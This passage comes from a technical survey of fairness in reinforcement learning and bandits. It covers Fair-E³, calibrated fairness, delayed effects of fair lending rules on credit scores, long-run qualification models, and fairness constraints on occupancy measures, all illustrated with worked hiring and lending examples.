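| Approximate-action fairness | nearly k^(1/(1 − γ)) |

Without a fairness rule, standard algorithms need a number of steps polynomial in all of these quantities. The bound for approximate-action fairness depends on 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the learner looks, and not on the number of states. With two actions (k = 2), k^(1/(1 − γ)) is 1,024 for γ = 0.9 but about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. A patient firm, which has the most reason to judge applicants by long-run value, therefore needs the most steps to learn that value fairly.

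### How Fair-E³ works

Jabbari and colleagues' own algorithm, Fair-E³, achieves approximate-action fairness. It adapts E³, an older algorithm that divides states into known and unknown.

From an unknown state, Fair-E³ takes a random walk, which is fair because every action is equally likely. The walk ends at the horizon, after which discounted rewards hardly matter. A state becomes known after enough walks to estimate its reward, the probability of each next state, and Q\* for every action.

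Before planning from a known state, the algorithm deletes every action whose estimated value is too far below the best one, so that no plan can favour a substantially worse action. It then makes two plans, one to collect the most reward within the known states and one to reach an unknown state as quickly as possible. It follows the exploration plan if that plan is likely enough to reach an unknown state soon, and otherwise collects reward. Jabbari and colleagues prove that deleting the bad actions always leaves at least one useful plan.

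A learner that tosses coins has to cross the whole row by luck. Fair-E³ relies on luck only for the length of one walk, then travels deliberately through the states it knows. The number of walks from each state is exponential in the horizon, but the total time is only polynomial in the number of states:

n⁵ × T\* × k^(1/(1 − γ) + 5) / (min(α⁴, ε⁴) × ε² × (1 − γ)¹²)

Here ε is the permitted shortfall from the best policy, and T\* is the time that policy takes to settle into its long-run pattern. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. For the 20-state row, with γ = 0.9 and both tolerances at 0.1, it gives more than 10²⁹ steps, compared with the million that coin-tossing takes. Jabbari and colleagues did not try to make the bound tight, so it shows how the difficulty grows but is of little use for estimating how long a firm would need.

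The guarantee also assumes that a policy's long-run behaviour does not depend on the starting state. The hiring example violates this assumption because the first new-college recruit never leaves. Even if the firm then hires only from the old college, it remains in a different state from a firm that never hired her.

### What the rule protects

The definition treats merit as the decision maker's long-run gain. Jabbari and colleagues defend this by arguing that a decision's later effects matter to its fairness, and that a rule based on immediate reward would forbid every useful short-term sacrifice. Joseph and colleagues add that the reward is already part of the learning problem, so nobody has to design a separate measure of how similar people are.

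But a firm's gain can be a poor measure of what an applicant deserves. The new-college applicant has a Q\* of 8.6 because she will help later recruits, while her rival is more likely to succeed in the job itself. Suppose the staff never learn to train new-college graduates, so these graduates continue to succeed only half the time. Q\* then favours the old college, and the rule allows the firm to exclude the new one forever, even though the firm's own poor training causes the difference. Prejudiced customers or colleagues could lower a group's Q\* in the same way.

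Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, raise a similar objection using the example of credit card fraud. If one continent has more fraudulent transactions, checking its customers more often may bring the company a higher reward and so satisfy the rule. Honest customers from that continent would still face more checks than honest customers elsewhere.

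The rule also never requires the firm to favour the better option. Tossing a coin every month satisfies it. So does what Jabbari and colleagues call "conditional discrimination", which means choosing group A whenever its candidate is better and tossing a coin whenever group B's is. If each group has the better candidate half the time, A gets 75% of the jobs. They reply that their rule is a minimum that any fair process should meet. The rule's weakness makes their lower bounds more convincing, since even this minimum slows learning, but it makes Fair-E³'s guarantee less valuable.

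The rule's most distinctive feature is that it applies during learning, whereas many guarantees for learning algorithms cover only the final policy. Jabbari and colleagues argue that allowing unfairness during learning could let the algorithm badly mistreat the people it learns from, especially if learning takes long or never stops. Exempting a small fraction of decisions would permit discrimination against an equally small group. The argument is strong in hiring, because a rejected applicant gains nothing if the firm judges better years later. However, the rule compares only options available at the same time, so an applicant in June may have a much lower chance than an identical applicant had in March.

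### Choosing in proportion to the odds

Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017) object in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* that Joseph and colleagues' rule lets a firm always choose a group that is only slightly better, or choose at random when one group is much better. They propose calibrated fairness, which selects each option as often as it would actually produce the best result.

Suppose one candidate always produces a value of 1, while another has a 40% chance of producing 2 and otherwise produces nothing. Their averages are 1 and 0.8, so the meritocratic rule allows the firm to choose the first candidate every time. Calibrated fairness requires the firm to choose the first candidate 60% of the time and the second 40%, which lowers the expected value from 1 to 0.92.

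In the bandit example, if the colleges' true success rates are 70% and 50% and a coin settles ties, calibration again gives them a 60% and a 40% chance of being chosen. When two options can each only succeed or fail, the gap between their chances of being chosen always equals the gap between their success rates, so options with similar success rates get similar chances.

The φ-fair rankings described earlier also match a candidate's chance of a position to the odds of deserving it, but those odds reflect uncertainty about fixed merit, and more data can remove that uncertainty. Here the recruits' results vary, so the firm would keep choosing the weaker college 40% of the time even if it knew both success rates exactly. That is hard to justify to the old college's applicants if the firm can't tell beforehand which recruits will succeed.

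An algorithm can't be calibrated before it knows the options' success rates. Liu and colleagues therefore measure fairness regret, the total amount by which options' chances of being picked fall below their calibrated chances. Their algorithm first tries all options equally often. It then draws a plausible success rate for each option, simulates a result from that rate and picks the option with the best simulated result. For k options and T rounds, fairness regret is at most about (kT)^(2/3), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

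Some recent papers use "meritocratic" for this stronger kind of requirement. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) requires each option's chance of selection to be proportional to its contribution to the group it is chosen with.

### Learning what counts as similar

All these rules tie fairness to reward. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, separate the two, because a college may want to favour disadvantaged applicants even if it expects them to get lower grades. They return to Dwork and colleagues' condition that two applicants' chances of being selected may differ by no more than the distance between them.

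Nobody could write down the distance between applicants, so Gillen and colleagues assume only a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it". After each round, the regulator names the pairs of applicants whose chances differed too much but does not say by how much. The algorithm learns the distance from these complaints while it learns the rewards. For k applicants with d features each, the number of rounds with a violation larger than ε is at most about k²d² × log(d/ε), however long the process runs. Over T rounds, regret compared with the best fair policy grows only as √T.

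This requires the distance to be the ordinary straight-line distance between features after a fixed matrix has stretched or shrunk them. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) drops that requirement and relies on an auditor who detects violations. Both approaches assume that the regulator or auditor has sound judgment, so the hard question becomes whom to choose for that role. They also allow some unfair decisions while the algorithm learns, unlike the rule of Joseph and colleagues.

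Gillen and colleagues compare only applicants in the same round. In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the condition to everyone who might apply:

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖, for all possible applicants x and x′

Here p(x) is the chance that an applicant with features x gets a loan, and L limits how quickly that chance may change with x. Suppose that applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that lending is profitable above 0.5, and that the profit or loss grows steadily with the distance from 0.5. Without the condition, the bank accepts everyone above 0.5 and rejects everyone below. With L = 5, the most profitable fair policy raises the chance gradually from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at 0.6. The bank earns less from applicants in this band, but applicants with nearly equal scores have nearly equal chances of a loan.

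Xue and colleagues' algorithms satisfy the condition in every round but require a known distance. With one to three features, regret grows roughly as √T. With d ≥ 4 features, it grows roughly as T^((d − 2)/(d − 1)), because the algorithm must also learn the best shape for the band along the whole boundary between profitable and unprofitable applicants. With ten features the exponent is 8/9, so the average loss per round shrinks very slowly. For one common way of measuring distance, a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can achieve slower regret growth.

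The policy p still changes as the bank learns, so identical applicants in different months may have different chances. Xue and colleagues cite a 2021 rule by Gupta and Kamble that compares current decisions with past ones, but only in one direction.

### Individual fairness when states change

The similarity rules of Gillen and colleagues and of Xue and colleagues apply to bandits, where decisions do not change later situations. Cimpean and colleagues extend individual fairness to MDPs by adding a record of past decisions. In their hiring simulation, applicants drawn from Belgian population data arrive one at a time, and the firm builds a team by accepting or rejecting each. Comparing everyone who ever applied would take too much computation, so the program compares only applicants within a window of recent decisions. It checks whether those with similar non-sensitive features had similar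 chances of being accepted.

The program learns a set of policies with different trade-offs between fairness and performance, so the people responsible can choose among them instead of fixing the weight of fairness in advance. Its policies were fairer across several settings, with only a small loss of performance. Achieving either group or individual fairness did not necessarily achieve the other, so a firm that wants both has to measure both. The simulation supplied the right decision for every applicant, whereas a real firm does not know whether the people it rejects should have been hired.

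*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) measures how much a person's qualifications improve under a policy, and examines whether the gain would differ if that person's sensitive attribute were different. In lending, this replaces future profit with the applicant's own progress as the measure of merit. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) uses a natural measure of similarity for MDPs, in which two states are close if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar next states. However, it applies the measure to demographic parity between groups and does not guarantee fairness to individuals.

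### Who bears the cost of exploration

Fairness between options protects people only if the options are people. In a drug trial, the options are treatments, and patients arrive each round to receive them. Joseph and colleagues' rule would then protect the drugs, and because it would keep choosing equally among them for longer, more patients would receive a worse one. The important question is which patients receive the treatments that turn out to be worse.

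Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, show that efficient learning can put the burden of experimentation on the group with the worse existing option. Suppose that groups A and B can both take an untested treatment, and that each also has its own known alternative. The untested treatment has a true value of 0, A's alternative is worth 0.5 and B's is worth 0.7. A member of A who tries the untested treatment loses 0.5, while a member of B loses 0.7, so an algorithm that minimizes total regret experiments almost entirely on A. In a simulation with 3,000 patients, B had no noticeable losses after about the first 200, but continued to benefit from what the algorithm learned from A's patients.

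Baek and Farias's remedy measures how much less regret each group has than it would if it learned alone. It then maximizes the product of these gains, the same Nash rule that Saito and Joachims used for rankings. In the simulation, sharing the burden this way raised total regret by 4.7%.

They also applied the method to data on 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between people. The table shows the regret for each race, divided by the logarithm of the number of patients.

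| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Nash rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Under the most efficient method, group C gained only 7.6 from sharing information with the others. The Nash rule raised this to 24.6 and lowered the total gain by 0.8%. Group B's regret more than quadrupled, which is fair only if one accepts learning alone as the right baseline. When Baek and Farias grouped patients by age instead, the total gain fell by about 6%. All these figures are theoretical limits calculated from a simplified model fitted to the data, and no patient received a dose this way.

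Practitioners have little guidance on how to explore and randomize ethically, a question that *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) calls understudied. An answer from medicine also can't simply carry over to employment, because a patient chosen for an experiment may get a worse treatment, whereas an applicant chosen for one gets a job. In hiring, exploration can instead hurt the firm and any better applicant it turns away, whose performance it will never observe.

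## Loans that change the borrowers: delayed effects of fair lending rules

A borrower who repays a loan raises her credit score and can borrow more easily next time, but one who defaults lowers her score and may end up worse off than if the bank had refused her. A fairness rule that requires more loans for a protected group may therefore lower that group's scores.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this with a single round of lending. If ρ is an applicant's chance of repaying, then

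Bank's expected profit = u₊ × ρ + u₋ × (1 − ρ)

Expected change in credit score = c₊ × ρ + c₋ × (1 − ρ)

Here u₊ and c₊ are the gains to the bank and the borrower from a repaid loan, and u₋ and c₋, both negative, are their losses from a default. A refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. In the experiment, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150, so a loan raises the score on average if ρ is above 2/3. A bank that gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default profits only if ρ is above 0.8.

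| Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit | Expected change in score | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.50 | +52.5 | lends |
| 75% | −0.25 | +18.75 | refuses |
| 60% | −1.00 | −15 | refuses |

The applicant with a 75% chance of repaying would benefit from a loan on average, so the bank's refusal is wrong when judged by her interests. The applicant with a 60% chance would probably repay, but a loan would harm her on average because a default hurts her twice as much as a repayment helps. Six in ten such borrowers would still gain.

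Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call applicants with a repayment probability between 67% and 80% "investment candidates". They also define "extractive candidates", whose loans earn the bank money but lower their scores on average. This example has none, because the bank loses four times as much from a default as it gains from a repayment, while the borrower loses only twice as much. Liu and colleagues assume that defaults are in general relatively worse for the bank, since it earns only interest on a repaid loan but can lose the whole sum on a default. If collateral reduced the bank's loss to the size of its gain, it would lend to anyone above 50%, and its loans would lower the scores of borrowers between 50% and 67% on average.

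### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues judge a lending rule by how much it changes a group's mean score. Suppose a group has ten applicants, whose chances of repaying are 95%, 85%, 75%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The bank lends first to the applicants most likely to repay.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the group's mean score | +10.5 | +13.1 | +11.6 | +7.9 | +1.9 | −6.4 |

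Plotting the second row against the first gives the outcome curve, which rises to a single peak and then falls because each additional borrower is less likely to repay than the one before. A bank that only wants profit lends to 20% of the group, which is to the left of the peak. Lending to between 20% and about 53% raises the group's mean score more than profit-seeking does, which Liu and colleagues call relative improvement. Above 53% the group does worse than under profit-seeking (relative harm), and above about 72% its mean score falls (active harm).

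Under the paper's assumption about the bank's losses, profit-seeking never causes active harm. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, and the relative size of the groups strongly influences which outcome occurs.

Under demographic parity, the bank lends to the same share of each group. It raises that share until its losses on the next borrowers in one group cancel its profits on the next borrowers in the other. If the bank breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying, the repayment chances of the last borrowers accepted in the two groups must average 80%, weighted by group size. Suppose the last borrower accepted in the advantaged group has an 85% chance. If the groups are equally large, the last borrower accepted in the disadvantaged group has a 75% chance, and the loan helps her on average. If the disadvantaged group is 18% of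 the population, her chance is 57%, and the loan harms her on average.

A small group is therefore at greater risk, because the bank can afford a large loss on each of the group's few members. Liu and colleagues prove that parity causes active harm if the group is small enough and lending to it at the majority's profit-maximizing rate would lower its mean score. For the ten applicants above, a majority rate of 80% would meet the second condition.

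Equal opportunity can cause the same kind of harm, but it is sometimes safer. Suppose the two groups' score distributions are identical except that one is shifted downward, and the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score. Suppose also that lending to every above-average member of the lower group would raise that group's mean score. Equal opportunity then raises the lower group's mean score whenever parity does, and for some group sizes it raises the mean when parity causes active harm. With other distributions, parity can be the safer rule.

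Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, which parity never does. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each. In group A, 30 have a 90% chance of repaying and 70 have a 10% chance. In group B, 60 have a 90% chance and 40 have a 70% chance. A profit-seeking bank lends to 30 people in A and 60 in B, which covers 79% of the people in A who would repay but only 66% of those in B. The cheapest way for the bank to equalize these rates is to cut the loans in A from 30 to about 25, although each of those five loans would have raised the borrower's score by 52.5 points on average.

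A bank that underestimates a disadvantaged group's scores lends that group too little, so fairness criteria help in more cases. For banks that can predict outcomes well, Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct method of raising the group's mean score as far as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the ten-person example, raising the lending rate from 20% to the peak at 40% would reduce the bank's profit from 1.00 to 0.25.

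### Two banks and the credit scores of 2003

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 credit scores of Black and white Americans, recorded in 2003. They set the population at 18% Black and 82% white. They used the records to estimate the chance of repayment at each score, counting any debt at least 90 days overdue in the following 18 to 24 months as a default.

When a bank loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's mean score, while equal opportunity and profit-seeking raised it by similar amounts. When the bank lost ten times as much, none of the three rules lowered the score. Without a fairness rule, such a bank lends only to people with more than a 91% chance of repaying, so it turns away many more people whom a loan would help. A fairness rule can therefore add some loans before it reaches people whom a loan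 would harm.

The scores are real, but the 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions, so the experiment shows only that parity can lower a group's scores under plausible conditions, not that it has done so. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) notes that the model also uses the credit score as a proxy for financial well-being. A borrower who pays for urgent medical care and later defaults may have a lower score and still be glad they took the loan.

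### Many rounds of lending

Lenders usually apply a rule for years. D'Amour and colleagues simulated many rounds of Liu and colleagues' lending problem. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes one of their results, that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity in every round and still violate it over the whole period. The following invented numbers show how many of the people who would repay get a loan.

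| Period | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both years | 68 of 120 (57%) | 100 of 120 (83%) |

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining data changes a comparison that holds in each part. The bank was stricter in the year when most of A's good borrowers applied. When a population changes, an auditor therefore has to decide which period the criterion covers.

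*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) studies the long-run outcome of such a process. In its model, each person is either qualified (would repay) or not, and the bank sees only a feature such as a score. The bank's decision then changes the person's chance of being qualified in the next round. Under a "leg-up" effect, people are more likely to be qualified after an acceptance than after a refusal, perhaps because the loan gives them better resources. Under a "lack of motivation" effect, they are less likely to be qualified after an acceptance, because they make less effort.

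Suppose a qualified person has a 90% chance of staying qualified after a loan and a 70% chance after a refusal. An unqualified person has a 40% chance of becoming qualified after a loan and a 20% chance after a refusal. This is a leg-up effect, and swapping the figures for loans and refusals gives a lack-of-motivation effect. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the bank chooses borrowers at random. The table shows the share of the group that is qualified once that share stops changing.

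| Effect of a loan | Bank accepts 30% | Bank accepts 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 52% | 64% |
| Lack of motivation | 68% | 56% |

The same increase in lending raises the group's long-run qualification in one case and lowers it in the other. Zhang and colleagues prove several results of this kind for banks that maximize immediate profit under a fairness criterion, in cases where the process has only one resting point:

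- If the groups respond differently to decisions but equally qualified people have similar scores, both demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the gap in qualification under a leg-up effect and widen it under a lack-of-motivation effect.
- If the groups respond alike but unqualified people in one group tend to have lower scores, equal opportunity narrows the gap under a leg-up effect. Parity either narrows it or puts the other group behind. This result requires the bank's gain from a good loan to be large enough compared with its loss on a bad one.
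- If the groups would have become equally qualified without any fairness rule but their scores are distributed differently, either criterion makes them unequal.

The process may also never settle. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations based on COMPAS data, where the decision was whether to imprison someone. Reoffending rates oscillated for 29% of the lack-of-motivation assumptions they tried.

On the 2003 credit scores with a leg-up effect, parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' warning about parity because the two models make different assumptions about borrowers who default. Under Zhang and colleagues' leg-up effect, a loan improves the prospects of even an unqualified borrower, whereas in Liu and colleagues' model, a loan helps borrowers who repay but lowers the scores of those who default. Zhang and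 colleagues say that in mixed cases like this, slight changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusions.

The most important assumption is therefore how a default affects a borrower's later prospects. Neither paper measures this, though Zhang and colleagues cite studies of group lending in which training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment. In their model, any support that makes people more likely to become or stay qualified, whether or not they got a loan, raises the group's long-run qualification, so support is a safer intervention than either fairness criterion. It may also be necessary, because if two groups respond to decisions very differently, no choice of lending thresholds can make them equally qualified.

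### Repayment is visible only for borrowers

So far we have assumed the bank knows how likely people with each score are to repay. In practice it has repayment records only for past borrowers, a limitation researchers call selective labels.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that checking fairness only among borrowers can be useless. Under equal opportunity, the measured gap between groups is always zero, however unfair the bank is, because everyone in the data got a loan.

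If the bank instead predicts the missing outcomes, errors in the predictions distort the measured gap. For the difference between two groups in the share of people who would repay,

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ × ε₁ − r₀ × ε₀)

where r is the share of a group that the bank refuses and ε is the average error among those people. Suppose that 50% of group 1 and 60% of group 0 would repay, a gap of −10 points. The bank refuses 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and its predictions for refused applicants are 10 points too high in both groups. The error adds 6 points to group 1 and 2 points to group 0, so the measured gap is only −6. The predictions are equally wrong for both groups, but the group with more refusals depends on them more.

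A program trained to reduce the measured gap may learn to exploit these errors instead of treating people more fairly. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore limit both the measured gap and an estimate of the distortion. They estimate the errors for refused applicants from people the bank accepted under any earlier policy, giving more weight to those who resemble the applicants it now refuses. This works only if the bank has sometimes lent to such people, so their algorithm encourages exploration. In partly simulated settings, the algorithm came close to the fairness and performance of a program given every applicant's true label.

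Selective labels also leave the bank less certain about some groups than others. Lee and colleagues favour exploring in proportion to uncertainty. They distinguish this from affirmative action because the extra chance of a loan depends on uncertainty rather than group membership. They also warn that learning takes time, citing an earlier study in which randomized policies overtook a fixed rule only after 50 rounds.

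Exploration can also harm the borrowers who default, even though later applicants benefit from what the bank learns. In Liu and colleagues' model, a bank that lends to applicants with a 40% chance of repaying, to learn whether they will, lowers their credit scores by 60 points on average.

Predictive policing has a similar problem. More patrols in a district lead to more recorded crime there, as Zhang and Liu note in *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms* (2020). Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the records show 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. If the police always patrol the district with more recorded crime and find one crime per patrol, the records will show 111 and 10 after 100 patrols. The data then seem to confirm the original choice. In simulations with crime "hot spots", *FairSense* (2025) found that improving the discovery of incidents elsewhere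 was important for long-term fairness.

### The price of fairness over time

A bank that lends to investment candidates loses money at first. Jabbari and Wang measure this loss with the price of fairness, the largest share of the maximum profit that a decision maker can lose by following a fairness rule in any situation the model allows. Their rule limits the difference between two groups' mean scores after the bank lends.

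In a single round, the share of profit the bank loses to a fairness rule can approach 100% as the permitted difference shrinks to zero, even if the groups are almost identical. This can happen if 99 of every 100 people in both groups are very unlikely to repay, and the remaining person is a good borrower in group A but not in group B. All the bank's profit comes from that one person in A, but lending to her widens the gap in mean scores, so a rule that allows no widening would wipe out the profit. The loss is small in absolute terms, however, because a bank with so few good customers makes little profit.

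Jabbari and Wang prove that, over many rounds, simple policies that prioritize raising scores can remove the gap at low cost. The applicant with a 75% chance of repaying shows why. Her first loan costs the bank 0.25 on average. If she repays and her chance rises to 90%, her next loan earns 0.50 on average. Since she has a 75% chance of repaying the first loan, the expected profit from the second is 0.375, which more than covers the cost of the first. If she defaults, the bank can refuse her next time. The calculation assumes that she returns to the same bank. If a competitor makes the second loan, it earns the profit that would have covered the first bank's loss.

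Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer rule also ends up better for the bank. They vary the weight a bank gives to fairness, from 0 (only profit matters) to 1 (only fairness matters), and reapply each rule to the population it has changed. In their main version, fairness means lowering the refusal rate of the group that is refused more often. They use the 2003 credit scores, with a loss of 150 points for a default and 50 for a refusal. For each assumed gain from repayment, they find a minimum weight for fairness. For any rule with a lower weight, some fairer rule does at least as well for both the bank and the worse-off group, and better for one of them.

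| Points gained by repaying | Minimum fairness weight | Score a Black applicant needs at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

When the bank gave no weight to fairness, Black applicants needed a credit score of about 655 to get a loan. The threshold for white applicants stayed the same whatever the weight. The more a repayment improves a borrower's prospects, the more a bank loses by ignoring fairness.

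Two features of the set-up favour this conclusion. First, the comparison counts the bank's results only after the population has changed, so it leaves out what the extra loans cost in the first round. Second, a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. If repaying a loan raises her score by 75 points, a loan is better for her score than a refusal whenever her chance of repaying is above 44%, compared with 67% in Liu and colleagues' version.

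The results also depend on the definition of fairness. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead tried to equalize the two groups' refusal rates, the rule also raised the threshold for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 when the weight on fairness was near 0.4. White applicants were 88% of the population, so the bank lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants, and it did best later when it put no weight on fairness.

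A bank's results can improve later because its loans harmed borrowers. In another test, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that borrowers gained no points for repaying and still lost 150 for defaulting. Lending to more Black applicants then lowered their average chance of repaying. A bank that measured success by the accuracy of its decisions appeared to improve, because it could now correctly refuse people who might have repaid before their defaults. A bank that counted only gains and losses on the loans it made showed no improvement.

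Refused applicants may also stop applying. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator that includes this effect and trained banks to pursue either equal opportunity or equal average wealth. The bank trained for equal opportunity met its criterion early and then behaved much like a profit-seeking one. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. The bank penalized for wealth differences closed the wealth gap, served nearly everyone and kept two thirds of the maximum profit.

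These results support measuring what happens to people after a decision, but they probably exaggerate the benefits of generous lending. In Palit and colleagues' simulator, borrowers who repay become wealthier and those who default lose nothing, so a bad loan can hurt only the bank.

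## Equal group outcomes over the long run: simulated credit, epidemics and monitoring

The lending rules in the previous section constrained each round separately, regardless of what happened to borrowers later. A bank that knows how its decisions change borrowers can instead look for the most profitable policy among those whose long-run results are equal, or nearly equal, across groups. In an MDP, this means maximizing the return subject to a constraint on what each group receives.

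### Fairness as a limit on long-run frequencies

Researchers write such constraints with the occupancy measure, the long-run frequency of each state and action under a policy:

λ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(state s and action a in month t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, ...

The discount factor γ gives early months more weight, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the frequencies λ(s, a) add up to 1. The expected return is the sum of R(s, a) × λ(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. In the example of the firm that hires one graduate a month from either of two colleges, γ is 0.9. If the firm always hires from the new college, the first month has a frequency of 0.1 and all later months together have 0.9. The return is (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1 = 8.6, as before.

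The frequencies also have to fit together, because the firm can be in a state only if it started there or moved there. For every state s′,

Σ λ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) × P(start in s′) + γ × Σ λ(s, a) × T(s, a, s′)

The first sum runs over actions and the second over states and actions. The return and these conditions are all linear in λ, so a linear program finds the best policy, much like the linear program that found the best table of rank probabilities for six job applicants. In each state, the policy takes action a with probability λ(s, a) divided by the total frequency of that state.

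A group criterion adds one more linear condition. Suppose the firm must give each college half the jobs over the long run, with the usual discounting. Under the best policy, the firm hires from the new college with probability 1/11 each month until it has its first recruit from there, and hires only from the new college after that. The return falls from 8.6 to 7.8. An MDP without constraints always has a deterministic best policy, but here the firm has to randomize. The long-run constraint also guarantees little about any one month. The new college's applicants start with a 9% chance of the job, and once the firm has hired one of them, the old college's applicants have no chance.

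Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, use this approach for group fairness. They separate the decision maker's reward, such as a bank's profit, from the individual's reward ρ, which is 1 for getting a loan and 0 otherwise. Demographic parity then requires

Σ λ_A(s, a) × ρ(s, a) = Σ λ_B(s, a) × ρ(s, a)

where λ_A and λ_B are the occupancy measures for members of each group. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among qualified people only. Some MDPs have no policy that satisfies parity. But if the individual's reward depends only on the action, as it does with a loan, giving everyone the same chance always works.

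Wen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bank, using credit-score data to set the starting population. An applicant's record improves with each repayment and worsens with each default or refusal, because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive credit. The bank tolerates a gap of 0.10 between white and minority applicants.

| Bank's policy | Reward / gap, demographic parity | Reward / gap, equal opportunity |
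|---|---|---|
| Ignores race | 10.43 / 0.42 | 10.43 / 0.37 |
| Fair if borrowers never changed | 10.41 / 0.14 | 10.43 / 0.11 |
| Fair given how borrowers change | 10.40 / 0.10 | 10.43 / 0.10 |
| Same chance for everyone | 10.00 / 0 | 10.00 / 0 |

Fairness costs this bank almost nothing. However, most of the gap disappears even when the bank ignores how borrowers change, so the experiment is only weak evidence that planning ahead matters. Wen and colleagues also chose by hand how much a refusal harms an applicant, because they had no data on how borrowers change over time.

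### Equal returns

Wen and colleagues' linear program assumes that both groups respond to decisions in the same way. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021) lets each group have its own starting point, responses and rewards. Its criterion, return parity, requires the two groups' expected returns to differ by no more than a chosen amount.

Equalizing the groups' returns is sometimes impossible. Suppose people in a good state get a reward of 1 every month, people in a bad state get nothing, and no action moves anyone between the states. If one group starts in the good state and the other in the bad one, the gap in returns is 10 under every policy when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

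Chi and colleagues prove that the gap is limited by how much the groups differ in their rewards, the policies applied to them, and the states they visit. If the rewards and policies don't differ, only the states matter. Their algorithm therefore trains a recommender system so that the states the two groups reach have similar internal representations in the network. They tested it on simulated users built from film and book ratings, with 32 recommendations for each user. Aligning the representations more often narrowed the gap in satisfaction between men and women and between younger and older users, but lowered the total return.

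A user's rating is a reasonable measure of both the system's success and the user's benefit. In lending, a bank's profit does not measure the borrower's benefit, so return parity applied to profit would require the bank to earn as much from one group as from the other without ensuring that the groups benefit equally. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, object to this kind of measure because a default can affect the borrower and the lender by different amounts. They instead train the policy on three goals: the decision maker's gain, the groups' qualifications and a small gap between those qualifications.

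*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) also keeps the decision maker's reward separate from the group's. But even with the right reward, a policy can equalize returns by making the better-off group worse off. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of agents cross a grid to reach a star. One group moves reliably, while the other often slips off course. The fair policy sends the reliable group on a longer route so that both take about the same time, but the slower group arrives no sooner. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their method can penalize the better-performing group when it would be preferable to raise the other group's return.

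### Equal rates every month, unequal rates in total

A return sums results over time, so a bad month can cancel a good one. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022) rule this out in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* by requiring demographic parity or equal opportunity at every step. They use the population model of Zhang and colleagues from the previous section, but their bank maximizes long-term rather than immediate profit.

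The stricter rule makes the problem harder to solve. A bank sees an applicant's score but not whether the applicant would repay, so it has to treat people with the same score alike. Written in terms of the occupancy measure, this condition multiplies unknowns together, so the problem stops being a linear program and falls into a class that is NP-hard in general. Deng and colleagues solve approximate versions of it and prove that the lost reward and the violations shrink as the bank learns from more episodes.

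Equal rates at every step can still add up to very unequal totals:

| Month | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| 2 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Both | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |

This is a more extreme case of Simpson's paradox than the earlier lending example. The bank treated the groups alike within each month, but it was generous when most of group A applied and strict when most of group B did.

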